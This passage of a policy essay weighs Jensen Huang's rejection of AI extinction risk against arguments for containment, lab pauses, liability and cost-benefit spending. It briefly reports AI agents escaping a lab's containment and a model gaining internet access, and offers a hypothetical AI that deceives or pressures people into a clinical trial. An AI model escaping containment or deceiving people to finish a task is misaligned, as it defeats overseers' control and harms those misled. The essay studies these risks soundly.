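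Labs also use their most capable models internally, including for AI research. None of the early steps in Cotra's account of a takeover requires the AI to be released as a product.

Huang told Klein that there was nothing mysterious about AI improving itself. Software has long helped engineers design better computers, which then run better software. He accepted that the cycle was speeding up but said companies would still need a release process, because no business could tolerate software that might change at any moment. A release process protects customers from untested models, but it doesn't protect anyone from a model that a lab is using internally to build the next one.

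OpenAI has since applied more engineering to this stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Huang recommends measures of this kind, but OpenAI introduced them only after its agents had escaped.

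Someone would also have to decide when a lab had become impossible to contain. Huang promised that Nvidia would close if it lost control of its technology. A lab's managers would have strong reasons to believe that the next fix would work, so an outsider might have to make the decision. A government could do that only if it had the legal power to close a lab before a disaster, which might require the kind of new rule that Huang wants legislators not to rush into.

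Nvidia itself could act as a check. According to 董, Huang said that Nvidia's computing power would never go to systems that people had not helped to evaluate. Nvidia supplies most of the industry, so a refusal to sell would be a serious penalty. But Nvidia would find it difficult to enforce this condition on chips a lab already owned.

Outside auditors could help, and Huang compares them to the independent auditors who check company accounts. Financial auditors work from written accounting standards and have a legal right to see the books. They can still fail, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning $52 million a year from it, about half of that for consulting. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a regulator to supervise auditors. AI auditors have no comparable standards, and METR could publish only part of what it saw at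 Anthropic because the company redacted the rest.

### Can a lab slow down alone?

Huang's programme relies on companies to stop when they should. "These are CEOs with agency," he told Klein, and said that a chief executive who believed a product was unsafe had the power, responsibility and incentive not to launch it.

Car makers had all three and still sometimes launched unsafe products. Engineers at General Motors knew by 2005 that an ignition switch could slip out of position and turn off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. Although product liability law applied the whole time, the company did not begin recalling the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and in 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

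The 1,300 lab employees whose letter Klein cited were worried about incentives. Suppose a six-month pause would make each lab's own systems safer, a benefit each lab values at $5 billion. A lab that pauses while its rivals carry on loses $20 billion in business, so it is $15 billion worse off. If all the labs pause, each loses only $2 billion in business and is $3 billion better off. Every lab would therefore refuse to pause alone, even though it would prefer a joint pause to none.

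OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a lab can pause briefly on its own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Amodei then announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

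Neither company waited for an exemption from competition law, so these pauses are good evidence for Huang's view that chief executives have a choice. They are much weaker evidence that a lab would stop for as long as a serious problem required. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during its delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A lab that can accept such a short setback might still be unable to accept one that lasts a year.

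Huang himself thinks some parts of AI safety require coordination. 冷眸 also reports that he called for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, because unsafe AI in either country would harm everyone. The same is true of two labs in California. If only one follows Huang's advice, its customers are no safer from the other lab's agents.

Competition law makes joint action risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers claim the company leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of joint safety talks.

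Huang's complaint that the labs want relief from existing laws is partly right. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, though a narrow one that would let companies discuss safety. It would not protect a company from lawsuits by people its AI had harmed. Altman said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

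Guidance would help only partly. The US Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, but its answer does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

### Why lawsuits cannot deter extinction

For ordinary accidents, the threat of liability often works as Huang expects. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it.

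The incentive weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. American regulators value each life saved at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, an accident that killed 120,000 people would cost more than the company was worth, and one that killed a million would cost its shareholders no more than one that killed 120,000. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. If people survived a permanent loss of control, there might still be no court that could enforce a judgment.

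The executives would die too, which ought to deter them more than any lawsuit, but only if they believe that the danger is real and that their own decision will make a difference. An executive who puts the risk at 0% won't be deterred, and one who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see no point in holding back.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes several remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first is strict liability, which already applies to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Victims would only have to prove that an AI system caused the harm. Under the usual negligence standard, they also have to prove that the developer was careless, which could be very difficult if the developer had followed normal practice in an industry where nobody knows how to make the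 systems safe.

Weil would also let courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. He would drop the usual requirement that the conduct be malicious or reckless. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. Their injuries might be modest, but the case would show that the system will deceive people to complete its task.

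The punitive damages required could be enormous. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, but no court could collect damages after the catastrophe. The same fault also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that costs its victims $10 million, so under ordinary rules the company's expected liability is $100,000. To make the company bear the $1 billion as well, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages whenever the small accident happened.

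That is 10,000 times the victims' loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Many developers also could not pay such a sum, so Weil would require them to carry insurance. An insurer with billions at stake would have good reason to inspect a lab's containment, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead.

His remedies also depend on smaller accidents happening first, and on someone noticing them and suing. Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known accident so far, may never sue OpenAI. Nvidia, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, so the decision could soon belong to an Nvidia subsidiary. Courts could adopt strict liability by extending existing precedents, but compulsory insurance would require new legislation. Huang is right that liability can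 make AI companies more careful, but existing law would not make them pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

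## Deciding what to do under disagreement

Since existing law would not make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe, governments have to decide what else to do about that risk. They can't wait for experts to agree on the probability, because the experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands and may still differ that much in 2030.

### What taking a risk seriously involves

A ship's captain can slow down in fog without predicting a collision. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) states the rule behind this precaution, which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

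The same rule explains why different institutions accept different kinds of error. Emergency doctors check for heart attacks in many patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. "When do you want me to launch, next April?" a NASA official asked. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but the physicist Richard Feynman later found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. That risk was far too high, even though it meant a launch was 99% likely to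 succeed.

People mean very different odds by "serious possibility", so a more useful test of whether a risk is serious is whether reducing it is worth more than it costs. A government that takes extinction seriously in this sense has to make somebody responsible for studying the danger, prepare for an emergency, and pay for precautions that are good value. A person has to be willing to change their mind as the evidence changes. Neither has to think extinction is likely or support a halt to AI.

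### What removing a 1% risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the "value of a statistical life" that American regulators use when they assess safety rules. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses that figure, which is slightly below the current official one. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth

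1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person.

American income per head is about $85,000 a year. The amount worth spending to reduce the risk can exceed a year's income because it reflects the value of a better chance of living for perhaps another 40 years. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones says, this could justify spending 5 to 10% of income a year.

Spending would probably remove only part of the risk, and the risk may be far below 1%:

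| Risk of extinction | Value per person of removing all of it | Removing half | Removing a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| 0.0001% | $10 | $5 | $2 |

The bottom row is the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for 2030. Removing even that risk would be worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. Halving a risk of 0.01%, the level suggested earlier as "too small to matter", would be worth $170 billion. Whether a risk is too small to matter therefore depends on how much it costs to reduce.

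These figures are the most that a reduction in risk is worth. The best amount to spend is lower because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last. Jones's model accounts for this. In his main case, he assumes that the risk is 1% over about ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 5.9% a year if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and to zero if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

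The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero when the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar brings about $3 in the main case and 30 cents at a tenth of that risk, so the break-even risk is about 0.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

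Jones compares this with Covid-19. The US lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely because Americans limited their own activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. This shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size when they can see people dying. Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount.

The least certain number in the model is how much safety spending would reduce the risk. In the main case, if the United States spent 1% of GDP for ten years, about $2.9 trillion, it would remove only 7% of the removable risk. Some precautions, such as isolating test environments properly, might remove more risk for far less money. But if nobody knows how to align very capable AI, even trillions of dollars might not help. A result of zero is therefore a reason to reject a vast spending programme, but not every cheap precaution.

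Jones counts only the deaths of people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size would raise the best amount to spend in his main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He leaves out disempowerment, which has no official price.

### Weighing extinction against faster growth

Jones's paper takes it for granted that companies will build very capable AI. Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would let them. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without such AI. With it, AI takes over the important decisions and the economy grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies immediately. The planner should go ahead only if

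(1 − *p*) × W(AI) > W(no AI),

where W is the total benefit people get from all future consumption, with later years counting for less. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W(no AI)/W(AI).

The acceptable risk depends mostly on how much people gain from getting richer. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. If the benefits level off at a rate that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. If they level off somewhat faster, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000.

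Slides by Jones (2025) give similarly divided results for a related model, with a highest acceptable risk of 33% in the first case and 2% or less in the others. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even a cautious planner would accept a risk of about 25%. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does for people who are already rich.

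Under these models, even a low probability of extinction can justify never building such AI. But the 0.28% limit is less reliable than it looks. Growiec and Prettner's published results fit their formula only if people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which implies that a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. With a minimum that low, people already have more than 99% of the benefit that any amount of wealth could bring, so faster growth is worth almost no risk. If the minimum is about $1,000 a year, the limits given by the same formula rise from 0.28% to about 9% and from 45% to 68%.

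Their planner must also choose between gambling now and never building the AI. In reality, people could wait until it was safer.

### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If very capable AI could halve death rates, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, equal to 0.4% of the world's population. A one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points. If a year of extra safety work removed a tenth of the risk, the initial risk would have to be about 4% or more for the delay to save lives overall. If AI could cut death rates by only a twentieth, an initial risk of about 0.4% would be enough.

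This calculation probably overstates the harm of delay, since new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials. It also leaves out future generations, who would get the cures even after a delay but would never exist after an extinction. But a delay helps only if people use the time well. If companies wait a year and then release the same systems with the same safeguards, they have mostly postponed the danger.

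### Invented probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can justify a probability of extinction applies to all of these calculations. Jones chose 1% as a benchmark partly because AI researchers gave higher figures in surveys, but those surveys don't measure the risk. Someone who starts from Huang's 0% will get a result of zero, whatever value they place on a life.

Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are true, but they don't show which rough probability to use.

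People who disagree about the risk can ask how high it must be for a particular measure to pay for itself. Suppose that incident reporting and outside audits would cost the United States $4 billion by the end of 2030 and would remove one-hundredth of the risk, whatever it is. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the measures would pay for themselves if the risk was above about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,500. People then need to agree only on whether the risk is above that level, as someone who says 1% and someone who says 20% would. The one-hundredth is as much of a guess as any estimate of the extinction risk, but auditors could improve it by measuring how many faults they catch.

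### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a bad enough disaster deserves attention however unlikely it is, anyone could justify any demand by describing one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more, until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems worth the money.

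Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this won't persuade Huang, who rejects those probabilities. A better answer is to limit the loss being counted, so that a more frightening description of the disaster can't raise the amount worth spending to prevent it. If we count only people alive today and value each life at $10 million, removing a one in a million chance of extinction is worth $10 a person, and removing a one in a billion chance is worth one cent.

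The problem returns if we count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, a one in a trillion chance of it is as bad as 10,000 deaths, and a government that reasoned this way could spend its whole budget on disasters that will almost certainly never happen. The case for precautions against AI doesn't depend on such numbers, so it is stronger without them.

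Another solution is to ignore any chance below some limit. In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men don't worry about it. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 every day adds up to 3.6% over a year. Anyone who uses such a limit has to apply it to the total risk, not to each day or AI model separately.

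Precautions can also do harm. A pause by one company might prevent a disaster, or it might give the lead to a less careful rival. A calculation that multiplies the chance of preventing a disaster by eight billion lives must also include the chance that the pause makes one more likely. At very low probabilities, a measure deserves support only if there is good reason to expect it to reduce the danger on balance.

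### Do the warnings do harm?

Huang argues that the warnings are harmful because they frighten students and workers, slow the adoption of AI and distract people from real problems. If he is right, decisions about what to do should take those harms into account, but the harms would not make the warnings false.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes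 were.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the rating for present harms such as bias and misinformation, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could be chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

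One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it.

This is good evidence against a simple version of Huang's claim, that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about everything else. But the experiments measured opinions after a few minutes' reading. Warnings could still take up politicians' time or researchers' money, since a parliament can't debate two bills at once as easily as a person can worry about two things. The experiments also took place in 2024, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have affected people differently.

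The evidence on students is much weaker. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, quotes Huang as saying that it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the country then needed more of them than ever. Ma cites figures from the hiring site Indeed showing rising demand for software engineers. These support Huang's view that the country needs engineers, but they don't show that warnings have discouraged anyone from becoming one.

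The survey of Canadian medical students is closer to a test, since some of them ruled out radiology because of anxiety about AI. But their anxiety was about a particular career, and Huang tends to treat warnings about jobs and extinction as the same thing. A student who expects AI to write all software has a reason to study something else, but one who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone has almost none, because a degree is still worth nearly as much.

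The Axios report of Huang's claim that warnings are scaring workers and companies away from AI gives no evidence for it. According to 董, Huang told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into AI companies in six months, which suggests that warnings aren't scaring people away on a large scale. But investment might have been higher without the warnings, and investors are not the same people as the workers who decide whether to use AI. A proper test would be to show warnings to some randomly chosen managers or school leavers and compare what they did over the next year with what the rest did.

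Extinction warnings may have less effect than either side thinks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in such a story. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raise concern more. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want the public to take more interest in AI, so they had little reason to play down the effect of warnings. If they are right, Huang should worry more about predictions of mass unemployment than of extinction.

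### Which policies depend on the probability

Some policies are worth having whether the risk of extinction is 0% or 10%, while others depend almost entirely on the estimate. The thresholds in this table come from the calculations above and are very rough:

| Policy | Risk of extinction that would justify it | Huang's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | None needed | Not reported |
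| Outside audits | None, or very low | In favour |
| Resilience to attacks and epidemics | None needed | Not reported |
| Much more testing and better containment | Very low | In favour |
| Spending several per cent of GDP on safety | Above about 0.3% | Not reported |
| A one-year pause that removes a tenth of the risk | About 0.4% to 4%, depending on AI's benefits | Only for companies that feel out of control |
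| Never building very capable AI | From under 0.3% to over 45%, depending on the value of growth | Against |

Ordinary accidents are reason enough to set up incident reporting for AI, even if there is no extinction risk. They were the reason for the system that has let American pilots report safety problems to NASA in confidence since 1976. AI companies mostly choose which incidents to publish, so compulsory reporting would also give Huang and his opponents better evidence.

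Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Hospitals can keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and governments can watch for new diseases and store protective equipment. These measures would help against human hackers and natural epidemics, even if AI never caused an attack or an outbreak. They would do little against a superhuman system of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so people with very high estimates of the risk will think them inadequate.

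Stopping development permanently would give up most of the benefits, so anyone who expects those benefits to be large needs a high estimate of the risk to justify it. Someone as cautious as Growiec and Prettner's planner would need only a low estimate, but the models leave out what it would take to enforce a halt in every country, possibly against the will of some governments. People who ask for a permanent halt therefore have to provide much stronger evidence than people who ask for audits. The short pauses of 2026 fall in between because a company can end one at any time.

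Huang and his opponents agree on more of this list than their public argument suggests. Dina notes that the lab employees asked in their letter for outside auditors, which Huang also supports. Ma reports that Huang thinks it is important to argue for guard rails on AI, and 冷眸 reports that he wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They disagree mainly about whether to pass new laws before serious harm occurs, and whether rival labs should be allowed to slow down together.

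Huang and his critics could narrow their disagreement by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify stopping. Huang has said that a lab should close if it cannot contain its experiments, and few of the people he calls doomers would object. Since a lab is unlikely to admit that it can't, outside auditors could decide, using a test chosen beforehand. The test could measure how often AI agents get out of a sealed environment, or whether they keep pursuing an aim after their task has ended. Someone who puts the risk at 0% should expect the labs to pass, and so has little reason to oppose the test.
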